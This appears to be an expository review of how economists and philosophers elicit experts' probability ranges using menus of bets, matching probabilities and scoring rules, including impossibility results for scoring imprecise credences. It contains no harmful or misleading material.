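# Eliciting experts' probability ranges with menus of bets when outcomes may never be settled

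## Probability ranges and the bets used to measure them

Belief elicitation means getting people to say how probable they think an event is, often with payments that make an honest answer the most profitable one. Most methods assume that the person has a single number in mind. An expert asked whether AI systems will be able to run a scientific laboratory unaided by 2035 may not have one. She can defend 20% by pointing to how long earlier robots took to become reliable, or 60% by extending the recent pace of progress, and her evidence does not favour any figure in that range over the others. If she says "40%" to get the question over with, her answer looks the same as that of a colleague who has good grounds for 40%.

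Economists and statisticians describe such an expert by a set of probability distributions rather than just one, and some of them have tried to recover that set from the bets she chooses. Having money at stake gives her a reason to think hard and be honest that a question on a form does not. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if reporting the truth is at least as good for the expert as any other report, and strictly incentive compatible if it is better than any other. Such mechanisms have existed for decades for single probabilities. For sets of distributions, Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill still called the task an open problem when they proposed their own solution in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*.

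### Sets of priors

An expert's *set of priors* contains all the probability distributions she considers admissible. The smallest probability that any of them assigns to an event is its *lower probability*, the largest is its *upper probability*, and the span between the two is her *probability range*. The width of the range is her *imprecision*. For the laboratory question, the lower probability is 20%, the upper is 60%, and the imprecision is 40 percentage points. A colleague with a single distribution has an imprecision of zero. Under each prior, the probabilities of success and failure sum to 100%, so the expert's range for the machines falling short is 40% to 80%.

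The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an expert's mind to a committee. Each member holds a complete and precise set of opinions, and the expert believes whatever the members agree on. The case for this view rests largely on examples such as two coins, one that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses and one that has never been tossed. A single probability of 50% describes both, although the grounds for it are quite different. With sets of priors, the tested coin gets 50% and the untested one gets a range that may run from 0% to 100%. Defenders of single probabilities answer that their theory does capture the difference, because one more toss would barely change an opinion about the tested coin but would change an opinion about the other a good deal. That is true, but the entry points out that it gives no reason to prefer betting on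 the tested coin, as many people do.

Philosophers disagree about whether a range is a considered opinion or a sign that the expert has not looked hard enough for her number. Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that declining to name a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary on the evidence. Miriam Schoenfield has argued that evidence always supports a precise degree of belief, which people fail to reach because their ability to calculate is limited. Experts probably give ranges for both reasons. An expert can also have plenty of evidence and still give a wide range, for example when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other.

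Several other quantities can be mistaken for a probability range. One is an interval of dates, as when an expert says she is 90% sure the capability will arrive between 2029 and 2060. She can read that interval off a single distribution. It is wide because she does not know the date, but her probabilities may still be precise, such as exactly 40% for arrival by 2035. On a graph of the probability of arrival by each year, with years on the horizontal axis, a single distribution is one rising curve, and the interval of dates is the horizontal distance between two points on it. A set of priors produces a band between a lowest and a highest curve, and imprecision is the height of the band at a given year. Abdellaoui and colleagues elicit bands like this for quantities such as the daily minimum temperature in Paris.

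Disagreement between experts is different from imprecision in one expert's probability. Five people who answer 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% disagree, though each may have a precise probability. The spread of answers in a survey of AI timelines is of this kind. If all five instead held the range from 20% to 60%, they would agree completely. Disagreement and imprecision are easy to confuse because the same mathematics describes both. Levi recommended sets of probabilities for committees whose members differ, and argued that one person can be in conflict with herself in the same way.

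An expert might also hold a probability distribution over probabilities. Suppose she thinks 20% and 60% are equally likely to be the right figure. These average to a single probability, 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%, and under the standard theory she should bet exactly as if she had said 40%. A set of priors attaches no weights to its members, so they can't be averaged in this way. Daniel Ellsberg's urn problems provide the best-known evidence on whether people's choices reflect this difference.

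### Known odds and unknown odds

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty is *expected utility*. A person gives each possible outcome a utility, which measures how much she wants it, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. For a bet that pays a prize z if an event occurs and nothing otherwise, the total is p × u(z), where p is the probability of the event and the utility of nothing is set at zero. If two bets offer the same prize, u(z) is the same in both, so the person should choose the one she thinks is more likely to win, and her choice reveals which event she finds more probable. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used this link to build a theory of subjective probability, with axioms under which a person's choices fix a single probability for every event.

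Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people make choices that no probabilities can explain. In the standard version, an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are the probabilities of drawing each colour, the first preference implies that r > b. The second implies that b + y > r + y, and hence that b > r. No single distribution satisfies both conditions.

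In both choices, the person takes the bet with known odds. The chance of red is exactly one third and the chance of "blue or yellow" is exactly two thirds, while the chance of winning either of the other two bets is known only to lie within a range. Economists call such a range *ambiguity* and the dislike of it *ambiguity aversion*. Ellsberg found the behaviour deliberate and orderly. He wrote that people who show it act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply, though they do not expect the worst.

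The pattern also bears on whether an expert who gives a range has a single probability that she struggles to identify. If she had one and acted on it, some probability distribution would fit her choices, but no distribution fits Ellsberg's choices. A competing explanation is that people may suspect the stranger offering the bets has rigged the urn, which could lead even someone with precise probabilities to avoid the unknown colours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some experiments have also found the pattern to be less common than its fame suggests.

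A simple formula turns a range into a choice. In the *alpha-maxmin model* a person values a bet at

[α × lower probability + (1 − α) × upper probability] × u(z).

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is her *ambiguity attitude*: the higher it is, the more heavily the worst admissible probability counts. With α = 1 only the worst case counts, and the formula becomes the *maxmin model*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. Applied to Ellsberg's urn, with the utility of the prize set at 1, it gives these values:

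| Bet on | Range of the chance of winning | Value if α = 1 | Value if α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| blue | 0% to 67% | 0 | 0.17 |
| red or yellow | 33% to 100% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| blue or yellow | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At either value of α the person prefers red to blue, and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", as Ellsberg's subjects did.

The same person does not always avoid unknown probabilities. If an urn has ten possible colours in proportions she knows nothing about, her range for any one colour runs from 0% to 100%. With α = 0.75, she values a bet on one colour at 0.25, so she prefers it to the same bet on an urn where each of the ten colours has a known 10% chance. With two colours instead of ten, she values the bet on the known urn at 0.5 and the bet on the unknown urn still at 0.25, so her preference reverses. Abdellaoui and colleagues regard values of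 α above one half as typical because experiments tend to find this pattern, with some liking for ambiguity at low probabilities and aversion to it at higher ones.

Suppose the expert with a range of 20% to 60% also has an α of 0.75. A bet on the laboratory milestone is worth 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30 to her. A bet against it has a range of 40% to 80% and is worth 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.50. The two values add up to 0.80, whereas they would add up to 1 for a colleague with a single probability.

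A person with a probability range can end up refusing two bets that together guarantee a gain. The philosopher Adam Elga considered two bets on a coin of unknown bias, where the first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails and the second does the reverse. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so a person who follows the maxmin model refuses it. The two together pay 5 whatever happens. Elga argued that refusing both must be irrational, that no decision rule for ranges can forbid it, and that probabilities should therefore be precise. Critics found a rule that does forbid it, and he accepted the correction. The example still matters in practice for measuring beliefs with bets, because a person may treat a bet differently when she already holds another.

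All the values above assume that the expert can rank any two options. Under the *unanimity rule* she cannot always do so. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, state the rule for events. One event is at least as likely as another if and only if it is at least as likely under every prior in the set. Truman Bewley had earlier given the corresponding rule for options, in which a person prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every prior, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. Suppose the expert can choose between the bet on her milestone and a lottery with the same prize and a known chance of winning. If the lottery's chance is 10%, she takes the bet, since even her lowest prior gives the milestone a 20% chance. If the lottery's chance is 70%, she takes the lottery. At 35%, the bet is better under some of her priors and the lottery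 is better under others, so she cannot rank them.

Having no preference differs from being indifferent, and a small increase in the lottery's prize can distinguish the two. If the prize rises from $100 to $101, an indifferent expert now prefers the lottery. An undecided expert still has no preference, because the bet is still better under some of her priors and worse under others. Under the unanimity rule, her range can thus be read directly from the lotteries, from 20% to 60%, that she cannot rank against the bet. But if the experimenter makes her choose, the rule does not predict which option she will pick within that range. Under the alpha-maxmin model, she can always rank the two options, but her ranking reflects both her range and her attitude to ambiguity.

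### Measuring a single probability

The lottery in that example is also the standard tool for measuring a single probability. The *matching probability* of an event is the chance of winning at which a person is indifferent between a lottery with that known chance and a bet on the event that pays the same prize. Under expected utility, it equals her probability of the event, p, because indifference means p × u(z) = m × u(z), where m is the lottery's chance of winning and u(z) is her utility from the prize. So m = p whatever the prize is worth to her. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, defines a belief of p as indifference between the bet and a lottery with chance p.

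In 2009, the economist Edi Karni analysed the usual mechanism for giving people a reason to state their point of indifference correctly. The expert states a number, and the experimenter then draws a random number from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. If the draw is no higher than the expert's number, she gets the bet on the event. If it is higher, she gets a lottery with the same prize, whose chance of winning is the number drawn.

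A false report never gets the expert a better bet, and for some draws it gets her a worse one. Suppose her probability is 40% but she reports 60%. With either report, she gets the event bet for draws up to 40% and the lottery for draws above 60%, so exaggerating matters only for draws in between. If the draw is 55%, an honest report would give her a lottery with a 55% chance of winning, but the exaggerated one leaves her with the event bet, which she thinks has a 40% chance. If she instead reports 20%, she does worse on draws between 20% and 40%. A draw of 25%, for example, gives her a lottery with a 25% chance, when an honest report would have given her the event bet at 40%.

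The size of the penalty follows from a short calculation. If her probability is p and she states q, she holds the event bet with chance q, and with chance 1 − q she holds a lottery whose chance of winning averages (1 + q)/2. Her overall chance of the prize is therefore qp + (1 − q)(1 + q)/2, which is highest at q = p. For p = 40% it comes to:

| Number she states | Her overall chance of winning |
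|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 100% | 40% |

The loss from a false report is (q − p)²/2, which is small for small errors. With a $100 prize, an expert who reports a number ten percentage points from her true probability loses 50 cents on average. Honesty is strictly better for her than any lie, but she has little incentive to work out whether her probability is 38% or 42%.

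Many people find the random draw confusing, and Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting the same mechanism as a list. Each row offers a choice between $20 if the event occurs and a lottery for $20, whose chance of winning rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The subject says at which row she would switch from the event bet to the lottery. The experimenter then picks one row at random and pays her according to her choice in that row, a method called *random selection*. It works if she never prefers one set of choices to another that is at least as good in every row and better in some. In one experiment that Healy cites, the list produced more accurate reports than the bare random draw. In another, which he ran with Alexander Brown, subjects misreported when all the rows appeared on one screen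 but answered truthfully when each row appeared separately and in random order. They seem to have treated the single list as one large decision.

Some people miss the best strategy even though the dominance argument for it is simple. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares the form of Karni's mechanism described above with a second form, in which a number rises from zero and the subject stops it when she would rather have the lottery. The second form produced more accurate beliefs in a population with enough inexperienced subjects, partly because more of them found the best strategy.

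The method is older than Karni's paper. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* credits its invention to Cedric Smith in 1961 and its first use to Ducharme and Donnell in 1973, and notes that it has no settled name. Healy credits the first use to David Grether in 1981 and thinks the method comes directly from Savage. Karni contributed a formal proof that truth-telling is the best strategy under assumptions weaker than expected utility.

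*Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) sets out those assumptions. The expert must have a probability for the event and treat it as she would a known chance when she chooses between bets. She must also prefer a higher chance of the larger prize to a lower one. Her attitude to risk does not matter, because there are only two possible payments and both cautious and risk-seeking people want the larger one to be more likely. This is an advantage over payments that vary in amount with the accuracy of the forecast.

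Ellsberg's subjects do not meet the requirement of a single probability. If the expert with a range of 20% to 60% and an α of 0.75 considers each row of the list by itself, she switches at 30%. Nobody can work out her range from that number without knowing her attitude to ambiguity. Karni's mechanism also requires the experimenter to be able to observe the event, and prove to the subject that it occurred, before the experiment ends. Healy knows of no strictly incentive-compatible way to elicit beliefs about events that nobody can check, and imagines that it is impossible.

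## What payment can and cannot do without an observed outcome

Eliciting beliefs "without observing outcomes" may mean any of three things. Sometimes it means only that the analyst need not wait for the outcome. An expert who works through the list of lotteries reveals her matching probability by the row at which she switches, so the analyst has it years before anyone knows whether AI systems will run a laboratory unaided by 2035. Abdellaoui and colleagues infer probability ranges from choices between bets in the same way. The experimenter still needs the outcome, but only to pay the expert.

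Others use the phrase to mean that nobody ever sees the outcome, and payment depends on a *proxy outcome*, something observable that is related to it. For example, a regulator cannot observe the share of a whole population that a new drug would help, but it can try the drug on a few patients. Sometimes the phrase means that nobody pays anything, and the expert only says which bets she would choose if offered them.

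A real bet gives an expert more reason to be careful than an imaginary one only if she thinks someone might eventually settle the question.

### Why payment must depend on the event

Suppose the expert sends a report r, the experimenter later observes some signal s, and the payment depends on both. If the expert gives each signal the probability λ(s), her report is worth

V(r) = the sum over all signals s of λ(s) × u(payment for r when the signal is s).

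Suppose two experts have the same utility function, but one gives the laboratory milestone a probability of 20% and the other 60%. Suppose also that the signal has nothing to do with the milestone, so that both experts have the same λ. Then V(r) is the same for both experts for every report r, so they rank all possible reports alike. If "20%" is strictly the best report for the first expert, it is also strictly the best for the second, who then does better by lying. So no payment rule based on this signal can make the truth strictly best for both.

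The argument also holds for experts with probability ranges. An expert who follows the alpha-maxmin model computes V(r) for each of her priors and takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values. If two experts have the same ambiguity attitude and their sets of priors imply the same λs, they again rank all reports alike. Larger payments do not help distinguish them, because V(r) changes by the same amount for both.

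A flat fee is weakly incentive compatible for any question, but it does not ensure that the answers are truthful. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021) therefore insist on strict incentives in *Constrained preference elicitation*.

Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) prove in *Elicitability* that payments can separate two beliefs if and only if the beliefs imply different probabilities for what the experimenter will observe. In their main example, a company knows more than the regulator about the share of people a drug helps, and the regulator tests the drug on one randomly chosen person. If the company states a share μ and receives 1 − (μ − x)², where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, its expected payment is highest when μ is its mean estimate of the share. One trial cannot elicit anything else about the company's belief, because the probability it assigns to a success depends only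 on that mean.

Healy, in *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, compares three researchers who hold quite different beliefs about a vaccine but all expect a single trial to succeed with a chance of 50%. A second patient is enough to tell them apart:

| Belief about the share of people protected | Chance that one trial succeeds | Chance that two trials both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| half, for certain | 50% | 25% |
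| none or all, equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| none, half or all, equally likely | 50% | 42% |

The first trial makes it possible to elicit the mean of a researcher's distribution, the second its variance, and each further trial one more such quantity. But if the share can take any value from 0% to 100%, no finite number of trials lets the regulator elicit the median or the most likely value of the company's distribution.

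These results assume that the expert has a single distribution and agrees with the experimenter about how the proxy relates to the truth. Such agreement is reasonable to assume for a random sample of patients, but much less reasonable for a panel's verdict on an AI milestone or for other experts' answers, since experts may disagree about how a panel would judge an unclear case. A payment based on the verdict elicits the expert's beliefs about the verdict, and reveals her beliefs about the milestone only to the extent that they affect her beliefs about the verdict.

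### A chance of settlement

Many questions are neither sure to be answered nor sure to stay open. Call it *settlement* when people accept a finding that the event did or did not occur, and let c be the chance that the expert gives to it. Suppose the experimenter uses Karni's mechanism but cancels the event bet and the lottery alike if settlement never comes. Suppose also that the expert thinks settlement equally likely whether or not the event occurs. If her probability is p and she reports q, her overall chance of the prize is

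c × [qp + (1 − q)(1 + q)/2].

This is the earlier formula multiplied by c, so it is still highest at q = p when c is above zero. (If the lottery pays even without settlement, or if a success is easier to confirm than a failure, her best report is no longer p.) A false report now costs her c(q − p)²/2. With a $100 prize, the 50-cent cost of a ten-point error falls to 5 cents if the chance of settlement is 10%, to half a cent if it is 1%, and to nothing if it is zero.

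Uncertain settlement is a kind of noise, and Azrieli and colleagues show that noise harms incentives less than it harms learning. If a random draw sometimes replaces the true observation, a statistician always learns less from the data, but payments can still separate exactly the same beliefs. The incentives are weaker, but the experimenter can make up for this by raising the prize. With a 10% chance of settlement, a prize of $1,000 restores the 50-cent penalty, and the expected payment stays the same because the expert can win only if the bet is settled. This works only if she believes that someone will pay her $1,000 in 2035.

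The strength of the incentive matters because experts care about more than the prize. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, measured subjects' beliefs about themselves. Under the matching-probability method, subjects reported figures 18% higher than their true beliefs because they preferred bets on their own ability to equivalent random draws. An expert on AI may have a public position to defend. Suppose each percentage point she adds to her true probability is worth one cent to her in reputation. If the prize is $100 and the chance of settlement is c, then once she is X points too high, adding another point costs her about c × X cents in expected winnings. She stops at one point too high if settlement is certain, and at ten points too high if its chance is 10%. If its chance is 1%, she reports 100%. In all three cases the mechanism is strictly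 incentive compatible for someone who cares only about the prize.

### Asking without paying

Without payment, nothing offsets any such motive, but an expert without one has no reason to lie. Experiments on whether unpaid answers are good enough have had mixed results. Healy lists one study in which paying subjects for accuracy did not change the beliefs they reported and another in which it improved them. He notes that, outside belief elicitation, people take fewer risks and act more selfishly when the money is real, and that the gap between real and hypothetical choices is hard to predict.

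Payment can also interfere with truthful reporting. *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) cites an experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson in which suitable instructions produced more truthful reports than explicit incentives did. Healy and John Kagel had pairs of subjects agree on each answer by chat, which let the researchers read their reasoning. Pairs who were told nothing about how the payment worked did well on easy questions but worse than any other group on hard ones. Healy tentatively suggests that the details distract people when a question is easy and may help them concentrate when it is hard. Most of the errors came from confusion, and very few pairs discussed departing from their true belief. Two of 33 did so with the list of lotteries, 2 of 34 with a formula that rewards accuracy, and none of the 27 who were told nothing about the mechanism.

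Abdellaoui and colleagues compared the probability ranges that subjects stated with the ranges inferred from their paid choices. The two were similar in aggregate, although the stated ranges tended to be wider when subjects had a lot of information. This supports using stated ranges in surveys, where researchers cannot run a betting experiment with every respondent. But the subjects were judging the colour of a chip drawn from a bag, and their reputations did not depend on their answers.

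### Why menus are the natural tool

Any payment scheme is effectively a menu, because each report entitles the expert to a package of payments that depend on the circumstances. When she chooses a report, she chooses one package over the others, so the experimenter can learn only what her preferences among packages reveal. Presenting the choice as an explicit menu lets the expert see what she is choosing.

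One menu seldom reveals enough, but paying for every choice from several menus can distort the choices, because some prizes are worth more together. In Healy's example, someone who prefers an apple to a left shoe, and a banana to a right shoe, may take both shoes if she keeps everything she picks. Bets can complement each other in the same way. An expert who bets on the milestone in one row and against it in another is sure of one prize, however wide her range.

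Random selection avoids this because only one of her choices counts. Savage credited the idea to the economist Maurice Allais, and experimenters have used it since the 1960s. Healy, Yaron Azrieli and Christopher Chambers proved that it is essentially the only method with strict incentives if we assume only that people avoid options that are worse in some draws and better in none. However, a 2011 survey found that experimenters more often paid for every decision (56% of cases) than for one chosen at random (25%).

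People do not always meet even that modest assumption. When Brown and Healy showed all the rows on one screen, 70% of subjects took the riskier option in row 14 when only that row counted, but 52% did so when any row might count. Some ambiguity-averse people may also treat the random draw of which row counts as a hedge.

Healy and Leo (2022), in *Minimal Experiments*, give a simple menu for beliefs:

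- $10 if the event occurs
- $10 if the event does not occur
- $10 with a 60% chance

An expert with a single probability above 60% bets on the event, one with a probability below 40% bets against it, and anyone in between takes the 60% lottery. Adding a second menu with an 80% lottery and using random selection sorts experts into five bands instead of three. Fifty such menus measure a probability to the nearest percentage point, while the ordinary list requires a hundred rows.

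The experimenter can ask other questions about these three options, but some have no payment scheme that rewards the truth. She can learn the expert's full ranking by offering the options in pairs and paying the expert's choice from one pair picked at random. But she cannot reward a truthful answer if she asks only whether the lottery is the expert's favourite. Suppose "yes" pays the lottery, which has a 60% chance of winning, and "no" pays one of the two bets, chosen by a coin toss. An expert who gives the event a probability of 70% likes the bet on the event best, so the truthful answer is "no". But "no" gives a 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% chance of winning, so the expert does better by answering "yes".

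No other rule does better. For an expert with a single probability p, each answer's chance of winning is a linear function of p. Two different lines cross at most once, so the better answer can change only once as p rises from 0% to 100%, but the true answer changes twice, at 40% and at 60%.

In *Constrained preference elicitation*, Azrieli and colleagues show when a mechanism can give an expert an incentive to report truthfully about their preferences. The experimenter sorts all possible rankings of the options into groups and wants to learn only which group contains the expert's ranking. For every result of the mechanism's randomising device, telling the truth must be at least as good for the expert as any lie, and for some result it must be better. Such a mechanism exists if and only if there is a list of menus from which two rankings lead to the same choices exactly when they are in the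 same group.

If such a list of menus exists, selecting one at random works. Conversely, any mechanism that works is equivalent to random selection from a list of menus. If the randomizing device is a die that shows four, for example, the options the expert could get by varying her report form a menu. Telling the truth must be best for her whenever the die shows four, so her true report gets her the option she likes most from that menu. The same reasoning gives a menu for each of the other results.

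Payments can be easier to design for a more detailed question than for a less detailed one. Any menu that helps show whether the lottery is an expert's favourite also reveals something more about the experts who would answer "no". An experimenter who wants only a yes or no must therefore ask experts for their favourite and ignore the extra information.

The theorem assumes that the expert can rank every pair of options and is never indifferent, so it does not cover experts who follow the unanimity rule. It covers experts who follow the maxmin model, whether or not they trust the device's odds. If they do trust the odds, the experimenter can do more, such as ask for their least favourite of three options and give them one of the other two with equal chances. But even a small doubt that the chances are equal can make lying attractive.

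Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, works out which groupings a list of menus can produce and the shortest list for each. With three options there are six rankings, and the possible groupings follow from two facts about menus. Only a menu of the bottom two options can separate rankings that differ only in the order of those two, and that menu also separates the rankings in which the same two options are at the top. A menu of all three options reveals the favourite but not the order of the others.

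Suppose the experimenter wants experts' full ranking of the lottery, the bet on the event and the bet against it, but is willing to let those who rank the lottery first keep private which bet they prefer. Three menus achieve this: the lottery and the bet on the event, the lottery and the bet against it, and all three options. An expert who ranks the lottery first picks it every time, so her choices don't reveal which bet she prefers. If she ranks a bet first, her choice from the full menu reveals which one, and her choices from the pairs reveal whether the lottery comes second or last. The experimenter has to leave out a direct choice between the two bets because it would reveal the preference of experts who rank the lottery first. Kumar proves that every list of menus that reveals exactly this much contains these three.

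He also considers shortlists, which are natural to ask for when there are many bets. With strict incentives, an experimenter can learn which acceptable bet the expert likes best, or all the bets the expert would accept, but not just the expert's top three out of a dozen.

Menus like these can also show that an expert has no single probability. Healy and Leo point out that someone with a single probability never ranks the 60% lottery last, since she would have to think the event both more than 60% likely to occur and more than 60% likely not to. Ranking the lottery first is more typical of ambiguity aversion. If the lottery offers a 45% chance instead, no expert with a single probability will choose it, because one of the two bets always offers her at least a 50% chance. An expert with a range of 20% to 60% who follows the maxmin model values the bets at 20% and 40%, so she takes the lottery.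 Her choice is evidence that her probability is imprecise, but experts with many other ranges would choose the same.

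## Why ordinary scores and single bets cannot recover a range

Paying an expert according to her accuracy works well for eliciting a single probability, but nobody can extend this method to a range, where she reports two numbers, without giving up something important. An experimenter also cannot work out the range from the matching probabilities of the event and its complement, because these also depend on the expert's attitude to ambiguity.

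### Strictly proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, such as a payment or a penalty. The rule is *proper* if it is incentive compatible for experts with a single probability, and *strictly proper* if it is strictly so. The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. An expert who reports q receives a penalty of (x − q)², where x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If her probability is p, her expected penalty is

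p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her report has no effect on the first term, and the second is zero only if q = p.

Karni's mechanism gives the same incentives as the Brier score. An expert who states q wins the prize with a chance of 1 − (1 − q)²/2 if the event occurs and 1/2 − q²/2 if it does not, so her Brier penalty lowers her chance of winning by half its size. More generally, *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) starts from an older theorem of Schervish's that every proper scoring rule for an event is equivalent to a collection of bets at different odds. The rule is strictly proper if the collection gives some weight to every stretch of odds, however short. A list of lotteries with no rows between 40% and 50%, for example, would give an expert no reason to distinguish 43% from 47%.

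Schervish and colleagues show that when an expert with a range must report a single number under such a rule, her report depends on how she makes decisions. If she follows the maxmin model and her range is 20% to 60%, the Brier score leads her to report 50%, which carries a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. If she reported 40% instead, her expected penalty at the top of her range would be 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. She would also report 50% if her range were 0% to 100%, or if she were certain that the probability was exactly 50%. If her range does not include 50%, she reports whichever end is closer to it. Under another strictly proper rule that Schervish and colleagues construct, the report with the same penalty whatever happens is about 58%, so the expert with a range of 20% to 60% would report that instead.

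If she follows the unanimity rule, she rules out a forecast only when another has a lower expected penalty under all her priors. This excludes every forecast outside 20% to 60% and none within it, so the forecasts she finds acceptable are exactly her range, whichever strictly proper scoring rule the experimenter uses. But the experimenter pays her for only one forecast, so she has no reason to disclose the others.

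### Why no continuous score works for ranges

Suppose the experimenter asks for both ends of the range, applies the Brier score to each, and adds the two penalties. The expert with a range of 20% to 60% can compare an honest report with a report of exactly 40%:

| Report | Penalty if the event occurs | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 40% to 40% | 0.72 | 0.32 |

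In both cases, she does better by hiding her range. In general, the total penalty is twice the Brier penalty of the midpoint plus half the squared width. The experimenter might try to correct this by adding a bonus equal to some multiple of the squared width. If the multiple is less than one half, the expert still does best to report a single number. If it is more than one half, she does best to report the widest range she can around her midpoint. If it is exactly one half, all ranges with the same midpoint earn the same, so she has no reason to prefer the true one.

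Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. Their Proposition 5 states that no scoring rule for probability ranges can be real-valued, continuous and strictly proper. A rule is *real-valued* if it gives one number to each combination of report and outcome, and *continuous* if a small enough change in the ends of the reported range changes the score only slightly. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a more general version in *Scoring imprecise credences*.

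First, suppose two different ranges, A and B, receive the same penalty if the event occurs. One of them, say A, has a penalty no higher than B's if the event does not occur. Reporting A is then at least as good as reporting B whatever happens, so an expert whose true range is B cannot find B strictly best. A strictly proper rule must therefore give every range a different penalty when the event occurs.

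Second, a continuous rule cannot give every range a different penalty, because ranges vary in two dimensions and penalties in only one. If a report changes gradually from 20%–60% to 20%–70%, then to 30%–70%, 30%–60%, and back to 20%–60%, the penalty ends where it started. Any rise along the way must be matched by a fall, so at least two different ranges on the loop must have the same penalty. Single probabilities avoid this problem because they lie on a line, where a path can return to its starting point only by going back over the same values.

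The proof's only assumption about how the expert decides is that she accepts any report that is at least as good, in both outcomes, as another report she accepts.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, reach a similar result without assuming continuity, but they require an honest report to be at least as good as any other under each of the expert's priors, and better under at least one. Suppose one expert's range is 0% to 100% and a colleague's probability is exactly 40%. The first expert's priors include 40%, so under that prior the report "0% to 100%" must be at least as good as "exactly 40%". But the colleague must find "exactly 40%" strictly better under the same prior, so no rule can satisfy both requirements. Singh and colleagues also show that a rule that only has to be proper must give every report the same score, which makes it a flat fee.

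### What each escape gives up

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that if we give up continuity, a strictly proper rule would need jumps in the score in every region of possible ranges, however small. An expert could then never be sure that rounding 20.4% to 20% would have only a small effect on her payment. A few jumps might be defensible, for example between a single probability and a narrow range, since a person who gives a single number may have much better evidence. Infinite penalties, such as for giving a probability of zero to something that happens, do not help either.

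Another response is to give up single-number scores. The philosopher James Joyce holds that if a person's probability is indeterminate, its distance from the truth may be indeterminate too. If the event occurs, the Brier score for the range from 20% to 60% would then be the set of numbers from 0.16 to 0.64. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also favour giving up single-number scores for eliciting beliefs. This may work for evaluating forecasts, but an experimenter who pays in money must convert the set into one amount. If that amount depends continuously on the report, and the expert cares only about the money, the impossibility result applies again.

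Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to give up strictness. They want to know whether accuracy can justify a person's beliefs, and for that purpose they think it is enough that a rational person finds her own range among the best. They add some mild conditions, including that a range must score better than another if all its probabilities are closer to the truth. Under these conditions, every range must receive the same score as some single probability inside it. For example, the rule might score each range by its midpoint, so that "0% to 100%" and "exactly 50%" always receive the same score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler acknowledge that midpoint scoring is useless to an experimenter who wants to learn the range.

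### Randomising the score

Singh and colleagues keep strictness but change how the forecaster compares reports. They start from the fact that people usually want a forecast in order to make a decision. Suppose a funding agency must decide how much to spend on preparing for automated laboratories. It pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of whatever its decision turns out to be worth. If she reports a range, the agency needs a rule for combining the probabilities in it, such as averaging them or planning for the worst case. The agency announces the rule in advance, and the forecaster uses it to compare her possible reports.

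A forecaster then never does worse by reporting honestly than by lying, whichever rule the agency announces. But if the agency always uses the same rule, different ranges can lead it to the same decision. In a simulation with a forecaster whose range is 40% to 60%, Singh and colleagues find that reporting "exactly 50%" earns as much as reporting the true range when the agency gives both ends equal weight. When the agency plans for the worst case, several other ranges also earn as much as the true one.

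Their solution is to choose the rule at random after the forecaster has reported. She knows how likely each rule is, but not which one the agency will use. For a yes-or-no event, the agency can draw a weight λ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and act on the probability

(1 − λ) × reported lower probability + λ × reported upper probability.

A draw near 0 tests the lower end of the range and a draw near 1 tests the upper end. Singh and colleagues prove that an honest report is now strictly better than any other if every weighting has some chance of being used and the agency has a different best action for each probability. A decision about how much to spend may meet the second condition, but a choice between two options does not, because many probabilities lead to the same choice.

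The proof makes the strong assumption that, for each draw of λ, the forecaster values her payment by applying the agency's weight to her own range. If her true range is 20% to 60%, she must treat the event as 20% likely when λ is 0, 40% likely when λ is 0.5, and 60% likely when λ is 1. Suppose her chance of winning a $100 prize is 1 minus the Brier penalty of the probability on which the agency acts. An honest report is then best for every draw, and reporting exactly 40% instead of her range costs her $1.33 on average.

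But λ is only a random number and tells her nothing about the event. A forecaster who keeps her own view of the event, whatever the draw, will look at her overall chance of winning in each outcome:

| Report | Chance of winning if the event occurs | Chance of winning if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 62.7% | 82.7% |
| exactly 40% | 64.0% | 84.0% |

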